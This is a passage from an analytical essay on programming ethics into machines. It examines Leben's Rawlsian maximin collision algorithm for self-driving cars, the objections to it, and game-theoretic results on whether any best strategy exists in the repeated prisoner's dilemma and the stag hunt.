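Leben leaves virtue ethics out of the comparison because it makes no definite predictions. In a note, he concedes that the repugnant game depends on a "potentially objectionable" step. The game requires knowing how much each outcome is worth, while the ordinary prisoner's dilemma only requires each player to rank the outcomes.

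### Why maximin

Leben takes maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". They would know general facts about human needs and society but not their own age, ethnicity, wealth or beliefs. According to Rawls, they would choose rules that make the worst-off person as well off as possible, because any of them might turn out to be that person.

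In Leben's interpretation, people cheat because their interests differ, so hiding the differences removes the motive to cheat. They would still have an interest in what Rawls called primary goods, which people need whatever else they want from life. Leben's list includes life, health, opportunity and essential resources. He wants a machine to compare how its actions affect these goods and to ignore happiness.

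Another advantage of maximin is that it can lead a robot to play tit for tat. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the robot can predict its partner's move. If the partner is going to cooperate, the robot can choose between 3 for each of them and 5 for itself with 0 for the partner, and maximin favours cooperating. If the partner is going to defect, the choice is between 0 for the robot with 5 for the partner and 1 for each, and maximin favours defecting. The robot therefore does whatever it expects its partner to do, and if it expects partners to repeat their last move, it plays tit for tat after the first round. This fits Leben's suggestion that tit for tat might be a special case of a more general rule. A robot that maximised the sum of the payoffs would cooperate even with a defector, since a total of 5 is more than 2.

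### What is supposed to be wrong with evolved rules

Leben briefly mentions local optima twice. He writes that programs playing cooperation games often get stuck in "local minima", and that a moral theory is needed to break out of "these inevitable traps". Later he says more cautiously that working from the bottom up can leave a system in "local maxima", which he describes as "good enough" solutions. The two terms describe the same problem, since a search that minimizes a quantity can get stuck at a local minimum and one that maximizes a quantity can get stuck at a local maximum. As an example, he reports that in Danielson's simulations, tribes of cooperators separated from tribes of defectors, the tribes went to war, and criminals occasionally appeared among the cooperators.

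This example doesn't show that a search was trapped, because Leben names no better strategy that the programs couldn't reach. Warring tribes could instead be in an inferior equilibrium, and the phrase "good enough" suggests satisficing, or accepting an adequate option. He also concludes from the tournaments that strategies like tit for tat are best for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, bottom-up methods found the best kind of rule for the game researchers have studied most. His stronger complaint is that tit for tat gives no guidance when helping one person means failing another, as in the trolley problem.

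The following argument is a reconstruction from these remarks. Selection keeps a rule that does well against its current rivals, even if everyone would do better under a rule that no program has tried. A designer can list the outcomes of a game, see which would be better for everyone, and choose a rule that aims for it. This is convincing for a game with four outcomes. But in a long repeated game, a designer can't list all the strategies either, and knowing the best outcome doesn't tell the designer how to get self-interested partners to go along with it.

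Josiah Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, objects to evolved ethics because it is unpredictable. He finds it "wholly unclear" whether evolutionary pressure in a simulation could produce ethical agents, let alone agents consistent enough to serve as a foundation. He instead favours consequentialism, which judges an action by how good its results are for everyone. He wants a machine that reaches a definite verdict in every dilemma and doesn't freeze or improvise when two principles conflict.

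Della Foresta's example is a motorway accident. A car speeds out of control towards a self-driving car with five occupants. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, brakes or accelerates, more than five people are likely to come to harm. In the next lane is another self-driving car, with one occupant, and the two self-driving cars can communicate. If the second drives off the road, the first can move over and its five occupants escape. Two consequentialist cars would agree on this plan. If the second car's manufacturer had promised to protect its own customers first, the car would stay in its lane. Della Foresta notes that buyers may find that promise more appealing, so manufacturers may face a cooperation problem of their own.

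His complaint applies to the evolutionary process more than to its product. Few people would have predicted that tit for tat would win Axelrod's tournaments, but its next move is easy to predict. A designer could let programs evolve, examine the winner and, if it was simple enough to understand, install it with no further changes. A rule worked out in advance can also behave erratically if it depends on uncertain measurements, as Leben's proposal for cars shows.

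### An algorithm for collisions

A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), summarises Leben's procedure for a car that can't avoid endangering someone. The car first estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action, and then follows three steps:

1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each action.
2. Choose the action for which this lowest chance is highest.
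3. If actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If nothing separates the actions, choose at random.

Suppose four pedestrians step into the road. If the car brakes, it will still hit them, and each will have a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger will have a 0.01 chance. In either case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. The lowest chance anyone faces is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so a car that maximizes the lowest chance brakes and hits the pedestrians. On average 1.19 of the five people survive, compared with 3.97 if it had swerved.

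If we swap the figures 0.05 and 0.01, the car swerves. A difference of four percentage points therefore determines whether the car probably kills four people or one, and a car may not be able to estimate that difference reliably in a fraction of a second. The rule gives the definite verdict that Della Foresta demands, but nobody watching the car could easily predict it.

The third step also needs more precise wording. Suppose one action is certain to kill five people and spare one, and the other is certain to kill the one and spare the five. The lowest chance of survival is 0 in both cases. If the program sets aside every 0, only survivors remain, so the actions tie again and the car chooses at random. If it sets aside one 0 from each action at a time, the next-lowest chances are 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, so the car saves the five. Philosophers call the second version leximin.

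Philosophical Disquisitions also discusses whether the car should consider how many years of healthy life each person has left. Leben replies that designers could include this information, as hospitals already do. The car would then need health data about strangers on the street, and the post warns of the social costs of collecting it.

A related worry is that the algorithm rewards vulnerability. A car that must hit one of two cyclists would choose the one with a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Leben accepts this result in his interview with Carroll but objects to calling it punishment, since the car is only choosing the less dangerous path. He also thinks the effect on people's behaviour would be small. Such dilemmas are rare, and a helmet protects its wearer in every other accident.

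### How much should the worst-off person count?

Maximin ignores how much anyone but the worst-off person gains or loses, except to break ties. In a constructed case, a car can give three people survival chances of 0.11, 0.12 and 0.12, or chances of 0.10, 0.99 and 0.99. Maximin selects the first option, even though one person gains only a percentage point over the second option and each of the others loses 87. The first option saves 0.35 lives on average, compared with 2.08 for the second.

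In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geoff Keeling questions whether people behind Rawls's veil would choose this way. He points out that survival is a primary good but a chance of survival may not be, so Leben's choosers are picking between gambles rather than dividing up goods. Keeling also appeals to the Archimedean property, a standard principle of rational choice. If you prefer A to B and B to C, there should be some risk of C so small that you would accept it for an otherwise certain A rather than settle for B.

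Extending the constructed case to 1,000 people shows how maximin conflicts with this principle. The first option gives everybody a 0.11 chance of survival. The second gives one person a 0.10 chance and the other 999 a 0.99 chance. Behind the veil, you have a one in a thousand chance of being the unlucky person, whose chance of survival is only one percentage point lower than under the first option. Maximin still selects the first option, and would do so even with a million people.

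In the interview, Leben describes a case that the philosopher Susan Anderson put to him. A car can swerve into a crowd, breaking one leg of each of 50 people, or hit a wall, breaking both of its passenger's legs. Under maximin, the car should hit the crowd. Leben calls this "crazy" but accepts it, because he thinks that any rule followed consistently will sometimes conflict with our intuitions, and that intuitions have often been wrong.

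This answer is reasonable for the broken legs case but weaker against Keeling. The Archimedean property describes how a self-interested person might choose between risks, and Leben derives maximin from the choices of self-interested people. If those people would accept a tiny risk of a slightly worse outcome for a very large benefit, they would not choose maximin behind the veil.

### Does maximin always lead to cooperation?

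Leben claims that the procedure he takes from Rawls is the only one that ensures cooperation in every situation. The claim fails in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if one player starts out richer. Take the usual payoffs and add 4 points to everything the second player receives:

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
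| Only the first defects | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Only the second defects | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The extra points don't change either player's incentives. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to it. But maximin now selects the outcome in which the poorer player exploits the richer one, while maximizing the sum of the payoffs selects mutual cooperation.

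Leben could avoid this by counting each player's gain or loss relative to the equilibrium, much as his table for the trolley problem already records changes from each person's current state. Each player would then gain 2 from mutual cooperation, while the victim of exploitation would lose 1, so maximin would select cooperation.

This version works in every game. If some outcome improves on the equilibrium for everyone, the smallest gain in that outcome is above zero. Maximin selects an outcome whose smallest gain is at least as large, so everyone gains there too. However, the rule no longer favours the poor. It treats a point for a millionaire and a point for a beggar alike, which is hard to reconcile with Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

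### Fair systems and an unfair total

Applying maximin separately in many systems can also leave the worst-off person poorer overall. Suppose one program allocates housing and another allocates training, and both affect Ana and Ben:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, equal plan | 2 | 2 |
| Housing, unequal plan | 1 | 9 |
| Training, equal plan | 2 | 2 |
| Training, unequal plan | 9 | 1 |

Each program follows maximin and chooses its equal plan, which leaves Ana and Ben with 4 points each. If both programs had chosen their unequal plans, Ana and Ben would have had 10 each. The programs could avoid the loss by considering both decisions together, but a housing office and a training office may not share data or even know about each other's software.

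Rawls intended his principle for the basic institutions of a society, whose combined effects a government can consider. In the interview, Leben acknowledges that Rawls was mainly concerned with policies and institutions, but he wants to apply the idea to individual decisions, which he says Rawls discusses briefly towards the end of his book. This may justify using maximin for single decisions, but it does not prevent the loss in the example.

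The same problem arises on the roads. Suppose cars repeatedly face a choice between giving three people survival chances of 0.11, 0.12 and 0.12 or chances of 0.10, 0.99 and 0.99, and everyone is equally likely to be in each of the three positions. If cars apply maximin in every collision, they choose the first option, and a person in such an accident has about a 12 per cent chance of survival. If they choose the second, that chance is about 69 per cent. Before any accident happens, the second policy is better for every road user, so maximin would select it if applied to the choice of policy. The argument is weaker if the same people, such as cyclists, are usually in the worst position. Leben needs to say whether designers should apply his rule to each collision or to the policy for all collisions, because the answers can differ.

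### Theorists can get stuck too

Moral philosophers also search for rules, and they may stop too early. Leben partly concedes this when he writes that both evolved morality and moral theories found "good enough" solutions by trial and error. He proposes abstraction as the remedy, following the example of the mathematician Leonhard Euler.

The people of Königsberg spent years of Sunday walks looking for a route that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, and they never found one. Euler ignored the streets and distances and considered only how many bridges led to each of the four pieces of land. Every time you pass through a piece of land, you use one bridge to enter and another to leave, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four had an odd number, so the walk was impossible.

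Unlike Euler's proof, which covered every possible walk, Leben's comparison covers only a few well-known theories and a handful of games, so a rule he didn't test could be better. The proof about gains does cover every game, but it shows only that one version of maximin passes his test, and other rules pass too.

One possible rule is to choose the outcome with the highest total payoff among those that are better than the equilibrium for everyone, or among all outcomes if none are. This rule passes Leben's test by construction. In the repugnant game, it selects mutual cooperation. In the collision with three people, where neither option is better for all three, it saves 2.08 lives on average instead of 0.35.

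In the interview, Carroll suggests a compromise between maximin and utilitarianism, and Leben answers that this would require a third theory to decide when to use each. Under this rule, the choice depends on whether a universal Pareto improvement exists. Leben could object that the rule neglects the worst-off person in dilemmas, but that is a moral objection, and it doesn't follow from his cooperation test. He appears to have stopped at a theory that passed his own tests, which is close to what he criticises in bottom-up design.

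Leben tells Carroll that he would prefer to program maximin directly, but that a learning system would be "close to good enough" if its outputs matched maximin in every observed case and there was good reason to expect that to continue. Such a system would be a hybrid, in which the designers use maximin as the standard for what the machine learns.

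## The case that no best rule exists

Leben's search for the right rule assumes that a best rule exists, and so does the worry that evolution will miss it. On a third view, there is no best rule. No single author defends this view in full, and it is reconstructed here from theorems about repeated games and work on the limits of computation.

Part of the case has a short proof, which Axelrod gave in his book. No strategy is the best reply to every partner, because the best first move depends on the partner, and a strategy has to make that move before it knows anything about them. Suppose the partner uses Grim, which always defects once the other player has defected. With the usual payoffs and *w* = 0.9, cooperating in the first round can then earn 30 points, while defecting earns at most 14. If the partner always defects, defecting from the start earns 10 points, and cooperating once lowers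 the total to 9. No strategy can open with both moves, and one that tosses a coin falls short against both partners.

A defender of best rules can answer that morality needs a rule that works well when everyone follows it, not a best reply to everybody. But a great many rules meet that standard.

### Infinitely many equilibria

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. According to the theorem, any achievable pair of average payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player more than mutual defection does and another round is likely enough.

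*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version of the theorem for players who value later points less than earlier ones. This version holds in every two-player game, but with more players it needs an extra condition, because the group must be able to punish one member without hurting the punishers just as much.

A constructed example shows how much the theorem allows. A senior and a junior trader both cooperate in odd rounds. In even rounds, the senior defects and the junior still cooperates. The senior averages 4 points a round and the junior 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on.

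If the junior defects in an even round, it earns 1 point instead of 0, but it also earns 1 in every later round. At *w* = 0.9 that totals 10 points, compared with 14.2 for complying. If it defects in an odd round, it earns 5 points and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 14, compared with 15.8 for complying. So the junior complies. The senior has even less reason to deviate, so the pattern is an equilibrium.

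The threat works because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so both traders would carry it out. Mutual defection also holds each trader to the lowest average payoff the other can impose. The lecture slides *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) use the prisoner's dilemma as the example of a game where this simple threat is enough.

A known last round does not always remove these equilibria either. Backward induction assumes that players are certain of each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long game with a fixed end, slight doubt about those payoffs is enough to restore roughly the same range of results.

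The theorem directly implies Danielson's conclusion that tit for tat's success shows only that it is one of infinitely many equilibria. Danielson also describes how this changed his field. In early work, including his own 1992 book, researchers expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible to solve in game theory, such as how to cooperate in a dilemma that players face only once. In later books, the economist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Brian Skyrms expected less of ethics and asked which equilibrium a group will reach.

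### Why a successful strategy can be replaced

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it does better than any rare mutant, so that mutants die out. If only one equilibrium were stable in this way, evolution might select it. But Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argue that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable when the future matters enough. According to Brembs (1996), in the review *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, their proof applies at the usual payoffs whenever *w* is above 1/3.

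Tit for tat illustrates the argument. In a population of tit-for-tat players, tit for two tats does equally well, since neither strategy defects first and each player scores 30 points in every game. Suppose mutation keeps producing a few players of suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Tit for tat retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and tit for tat scores 23.7 points. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection, both players cooperate from the second round on, and it scores 27. Tit for two tats therefore does slightly better overall and spreads. Once it is common, suspicious tit for tat scores 32 points in most of its games, more than the 30 that tit-for-two-tats players score with each other, so it can spread too.

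The same thing can happen to other strategies because a player who meets a copy of itself encounters only a few of the possible histories of play. A mutant can behave differently in histories that never arise and still score exactly as well as the natives. Whether that difference helps or hurts then depends on which other mutants appear.

The twin may also spread by luck. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, describe "indirect invasions", in which a harmless mutant drifts into the population and allows another to enter that could not have done so alone. In a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, both types earn 30 points from each opponent. A constant defector earns 50 points from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player, so it averages more than 30 once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9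 of the population.

Drift can undermine defection in the same way. Suspicious tit for tat never cooperates among constant defectors, so it scores the same as they do and its share of the population can grow by chance. A newcomer that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner earns 27 points from suspicious players and 8.1 from constant defectors. It outscores the existing players, who earn 10 from each other, when suspicious players make up just over a tenth of the population. Cooperation can then spread from a single newcomer, without a group of cooperators arriving together.

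To see whether this happens in practice, García and van Veelen simulated programs of unlimited size. They started with a population of constant defectors and let mutations add or delete parts of each program or change its moves. Average payoffs repeatedly rose and collapsed. In their earlier work, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

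They conclude that more intelligent strategies would not end the cycle, because the theorem covers every deterministic strategy. How new strategies arise matters more, since it affects how much time a population spends cooperating. They also warn against short simulations. An experiment from 1993 bred cooperative programs from defectors, but most of its runs lasted only 200 generations, too few to show whether cooperation would later collapse.

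These results depend on players executing their strategies perfectly. If players sometimes make mistakes, every possible history sometimes occurs, so any difference between a mutant and the established strategy will show up in play. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Both constant defection and a modified tit for tat meet this condition. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* suggests that the original result may be a technicality that relies on unrealistically perfect players.

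The 1989 result is a good reason not to rely too much on Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem alone, but it does not restore a single best rule. When players make mistakes, a cooperative strategy can be stable after all, and so can constant defection. That leaves the problem of choosing between stable strategies.

Randomising does not generally prevent invasion either. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) considers strategies that remember one round and leave every response partly to chance. It proves that some other strategy can invade each of them, except those in a special class called equalizers.

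### Strategies since tit for tat

Later research on particular strategies supports the view that a strategy's success depends on the other strategies in the population. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* makes this point about Axelrod's tournaments. The clearest example is the effect of players' mistakes.

Once a mistake has set two tit-for-tat players alternating between cooperating and defecting, a second mistake can restore mutual cooperation or leave both defecting constantly, and a third can start the alternation again. Over a long game, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) calculate in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that they average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this long-run average, because the mistakes that repair cooperation become rarer too.

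**Generous tit for tat** also copies cooperation, but it answers a defection with cooperation with some probability *q*. A higher *q* ends quarrels sooner but makes exploitation more attractive. Suppose the game is so long that only average points matter. As with ordinary tit for tat, only two ways of exploiting it need checking:

- A constant defector meets cooperation with probability *q* and averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. This is more than 3 if *q* exceeds 1/2.
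- A player who alternates gets 5 points when defecting and an average of 3*q* when cooperating, or (5 + 3*q*)/2 overall. This is more than 3 if *q* exceeds 1/3.

The most forgiving value that deters both is therefore 1/3. Two players who use it resume cooperation three rounds after a mistake on average. In a shorter game, the limit is 1 − 2/(3*w*). It falls to about 0.26 at *w* = 0.9 and to zero at *w* = 2/3, where only strict tit for tat still deters the alternating player.

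Generous tit for tat does best among players who cooperate but make mistakes, after another strategy has removed the defectors. Brembs describes a simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that began with 99 random strategies and one close to tit for tat. Strategies that almost always defected spread first by exploiting the most forgiving players. When their victims had nearly died out, the strategy close to tit for tat took over, and a generous version then replaced it. Without a strict strategy at the start, the defectors could have won.

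**Win-stay, lose-shift** repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. That player earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, because after one accidental defection it keeps earning 5 and so keeps defecting. This prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift and making the population vulnerable to defectors.

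In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund let each strategy depend on its own last move as well as its partner's. Brembs reports that a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift took over in more than 80 per cent of their simulations.

The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it cooperates in every second round against a constant defector. The defector then averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points, as much as two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other. At *w* = 0.9, the defector does slightly better, with 31.1 points to their 30, because its first 5 points come at the start. In its pure form, the strategy is therefore not even an equilibrium with these numbers. According to Brembs, cooperating slightly less often after mutual defection can make it stable against constant defectors.

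Imhof and colleagues show how the result depends on the payoffs. In their model, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the partner *b*. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift each average *b* − *c*, while a constant defector who exploits one averages *b*/2. The strategy can hold out against defectors only if *b* is more than twice *c*. They also calculated how much of the time a population of 10,000 would spend on each strategy if mutations were very rare. The generous players here forgive a tenth of defections:

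| Benefit for each unit of cost | Constant defection | Generous tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 36% | 63% | under 1% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 67% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 2% | 94% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Ordinary tit for tat and unconditional cooperation make up the remaining fractions of a per cent. Tit for tat never dominates, but it helps win-stay, lose-shift replace defectors. In a model without the generous strategy, win-stay, lose-shift needs a benefit of at least three times the cost to replace them if tit for tat is absent, but only twice the cost if it is present. This is because tit for tat displaces the defectors and then loses to win-stay, lose-shift.

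*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) finds that the most successful strategy also depends on what players can remember. When cooperation requires little sacrifice, generous tit for tat does well among strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, while win-stay, lose-shift works best when players also take their own last move into account.

Which strategy does best also depends on whether players move at the same time or take turns. When they take turns, win-stay, lose-shift no longer restores cooperation after a mistake. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports 106.5 points for two win-stay, lose-shift players, 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players, and 174.8 for two players of Forgiver, a strategy that punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again. Yet constant defection and Grim are the only strict equilibria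 among the paper's 26 strategies. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that no cooperative strategy with a one-round memory is evolutionarily stable when players take turns and make errors.

### Extortion and machine training

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that fix a relation between the two players' scores whatever the partner does. Some are extortionate. García and van Veelen describe a player who can guarantee twice the partner's payoff, where payoff means the gain over the 1 point a round that mutual defection pays.

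One such strategy for the usual payoffs looks like this. In the last column, a player's gain is the payoff minus 1.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's gain minus twice the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 7/9 | −2/9 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | −1 | −1 − 8 = −9 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 2/3 | +2/3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
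| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the change in the extortioner's cooperation, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these changes must average zero. Each number in the last column is nine times the change beside it, so that column also averages zero. The extortioner's average gain is therefore exactly twice the partner's, whatever the partner does.

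A partner who always cooperates averages 2.25 points a round, and the extortioner averages 3.5. Resisting only lowers the partner's score, so a partner who cares only about its own score gives in. Extortion therefore works best in a pair, against a partner who adapts to it and can't leave.

In a population, extortioners also meet each other. Each demands twice the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so each earns 1 point a round. An unconditional cooperator who joins them earns 2.25 and spreads. García and van Veelen report that extortion can help cooperation get started but is never a stable outcome of evolution. Yandell's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* describes a later paper that also found a selfish strategy failing over time in an evolving population.

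Machine training has since produced strategies that few people would have written by hand. In the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning, programs trained against more than 170 opponents won tournaments against that collection. They do best against those opponents because they were trained on them, so a new set may require new training.

Strategies can also use a longer memory. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* argues that remembering two rounds instead of one helps mainly when players make mistakes, because it lets a player wait for a second defection before retaliating.

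In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies. No single strategy did well in all the conditions they tried. Successful strategies often had properties in common, including a tendency to avoid defecting first, to retaliate and to forgive.

That last finding fits the third view less well. If the exact winner changes but winners keep resembling each other, there may be a best kind of strategy for a wide range of conditions, even if no single strategy is best. Extortion and constant defection are exceptions, but they do well only where partners give in or where cooperation brings little benefit.

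### Rules that are cheap enough to use

Even if a best rule exists, nobody may be able to work it out or follow it. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander develops a related idea in *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007), which treats moral principles as rules of thumb for people who can't calculate the best action every time. In his models, people in social networks interact with their neighbours and imitate those who do well. Cooperation and fair division can spread under many conditions, though not all. A moral rule can then serve people well over a lifetime even if it gives the wrong answer in some cases.

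On this account, being easy to follow is part of what makes a rule good. Following tit for tat requires remembering only the partner's last move. A rule that scored a little higher but required a complete model of the partner might be worse for any creature that has to use it.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies the mathematics of how much computation problems require to moral theories. He starts with the example of choosing ingredients at a salad bar. If each ingredient simply adds its own tastiness, you can consider them one by one. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still taste awful together. To be sure of the best salad, you then have to compare every combination. With 30 ingredients, there are more than a billion, and checking one per second would take about 34 years.

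A faster computer is of limited help because each added ingredient doubles the work. At a billion combinations per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, but work that doubles with each ingredient eventually outgrows any such power.

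Moral choices can interact in the same way, as the housing and training plans for Ana and Ben did. With 30 such programs and two possible plans for each, there would be over a billion combinations to compare.

Stenseke finds similar difficulties in all the moral theories he examines. A machine that judges actions by their results must search through plans and predict uncertain effects. A machine that follows duties must apply general rules and reason about what they imply, and one that learns virtues may need too many examples. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers must accept less than optimal answers to get them in time.

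A simpler approach is to ask which strategy would be best if everybody used it. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2021) studies this "Kantian" way of choosing. It recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in some other games it recommends that everyone randomise. Suppose 20 people can each enter a prize draw, and someone wins only by being the sole entrant. Nobody wins if they all enter or all stay out. The best common rule is for each to enter with probability 1/20.

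In general, though, finding the best common rule is hard even for two players whose positions are identical. Istrate proves this with a network that links people who can work together. Each player names one person, and both score 1 if the two people named are linked and 0 otherwise. The best common strategy is to choose at random from the largest group whose members are all linked to each other. For a group of four, this succeeds three quarters of the time, because it fails only when both players name the same person. So anyone who could always find the best score could also find the size of the largest such group, which is an NP-hard problem. No one knows a method that solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

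These results concern the worst cases, and a real robot may face easier ones or get close enough to the best answer by approximating it. The results also don't show that there is no best answer, because the largest group in Istrate's network exists whether or not anyone finds it. Limited computation is therefore a good argument for accepting adequate rules, but the claim that no best rule exists depends on the earlier arguments.

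### Better and worse equilibria

One objection is that some of the many equilibria are better than others. Everyone does better when all play tit for tat than when all defect, so Leben could accept the folk theorem and still say that a moral theory should lead people from defection to cooperation.

Pareto's test settles this case but not the choice between equal cooperation and the two traders' arrangement. Equal cooperation gives each player 3 points a round, while the traders' arrangement gives the senior 4 and the junior 1.5. No alternative would help the junior without leaving the senior worse off, so a critic of the arrangement has to appeal to fairness.

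Binmore replies in *Natural Justice* (2005) that people evolved a sense of fairness because groups with many possible equilibria needed a quick and peaceful way to settle on one. He traces this sense to sharing food. A hunter who doesn't know whether he will be lucky tomorrow has reason to agree today that lucky hunters will share. Because he doesn't know which side of the bargain he will be on, he is in much the same position as someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

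Binmore also has his own reason for expecting an equal division. Suppose one equilibrium pays two people 9 and 2 points, with a coin toss deciding who gets which, and another pays them 4 each. Behind the veil, the first looks better because it averages 5.5 points. But once the veil lifts, the person with 2 points will want to toss the coin again, and no outside authority can make them accept the result. Only the equal division gives neither person a reason to reopen the agreement. Binmore accepts that the higher total would win if somebody could enforce the original agreement.

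This lets defenders of the third view rank equilibria without claiming that one of them is the moral truth. It also brings Binmore close to Leben, since both use Rawls's veil and favour the worse-off player in simple cases. They disagree about why the result has authority, because Leben thinks the function of morality singles out one principle, while Binmore thinks a fairness norm has authority only because people actually use it to coordinate.

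Binmore's account still needs a standard for comparing one person's gains with another's, and he thinks cultures develop such standards over time. The senior trader gains 3 points a round over mutual defection, and the junior gains half a point. A culture that counted six of the senior's points as equal to one of the junior's would consider the arrangement perfectly fair. Binmore can explain how such a standard might arise and why both traders might accept it. A critic who says they should use a different standard needs a reason from outside the equilibrium they have already reached.

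## Why selection and learning stop at an inferior rule

When *w* is 0.9, players in a population of tit for tat earn three times as much as players in a population of constant defectors. A process that rewards high scores can still settle on defection, because it compares each strategy with the others present at the time, not with what everyone could earn by changing together. Whether it settles there depends on the game, the starting population, the size of the steps and the time available.

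### Basins of attraction

Suppose a share *p* of a large population plays tit for tat, everyone else always defects, and players meet at random. With the same scores as before at *w* = 0.9, the averages are

tit for tat: 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 21*p*

constant defection: 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 4*p*.

Tit for tat does better when 17*p* is greater than 1, so its share must be above 1/17 (about 5.9 per cent). Suppose each strategy's share of the next generation is proportional to its total score in this one. If tit for tat starts at 5 per cent, it falls to 4.9 per cent in the next generation and keeps falling until it dies out. If it starts at 10 per cent, it rises to 10.6 per cent and eventually takes over.

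A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in the same final state. Here, every share below 1/17 is in the basin of defection, and every share above it is in the basin of cooperation. This threshold is a little higher than the 1/21 that a small group of newcomers needed in Axelrod's argument. Defectors hardly ever met the newcomers in that argument, but here they meet them often enough to profit from exploiting them.

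The basin of defection is small, so if every starting share of tit for tat were equally likely, sixteen populations in seventeen would end up cooperating. But a process that begins with defectors and relies on mutations starts deep inside that basin. In a population of 1,000, about 59 players would have to play tit for tat at the same time before selection favored them.

For other values of *w*, the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1):

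| *w* | Average length of a game | Share of tit for tat needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 rounds | 27% |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.5% |

A designer who makes the games longer therefore shrinks the basin of defection without changing any strategy.

### The stag hunt

In other games, the inferior outcome has the larger basin. Suppose that in Leben's Stag Hunt a shared stag is worth 4 points to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, while a lone stag hunter still gets nothing. If a share *x* of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4*x* on average and a hare hunter always earns 3. Hunting stag therefore earns more only if more than three quarters of the population does it, compared with more than half under Leben's numbers.

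So three quarters of the possible starting shares now lead to a population of hare hunters, who would all prefer that everyone hunted stag. A clever player can't escape this alone, because when 70 per cent hunt stag, a stag hunter expects 2.8 points and does better by switching to hares.

Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff dominant, because everyone scores more in it. They call the hare equilibrium risk dominant, because if your partner is equally likely to hunt either animal, hunting hare brings 3 points on average and hunting stag brings 2.

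When hares are worth more, a population gets stuck hunting them from more starting points but loses less by doing so. If a hare is worth *h* points, stag hunting spreads only when more than *h*/4 of the population already hunts stag, and a population stuck on hares loses 4 − *h* points per player compared with one that hunts stag. At *h* = 3, the population gets stuck from three quarters of the starting points and loses 1 point per player. At *h* = 1, it gets stuck from only a quarter of them but loses 3.

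### Rare errors

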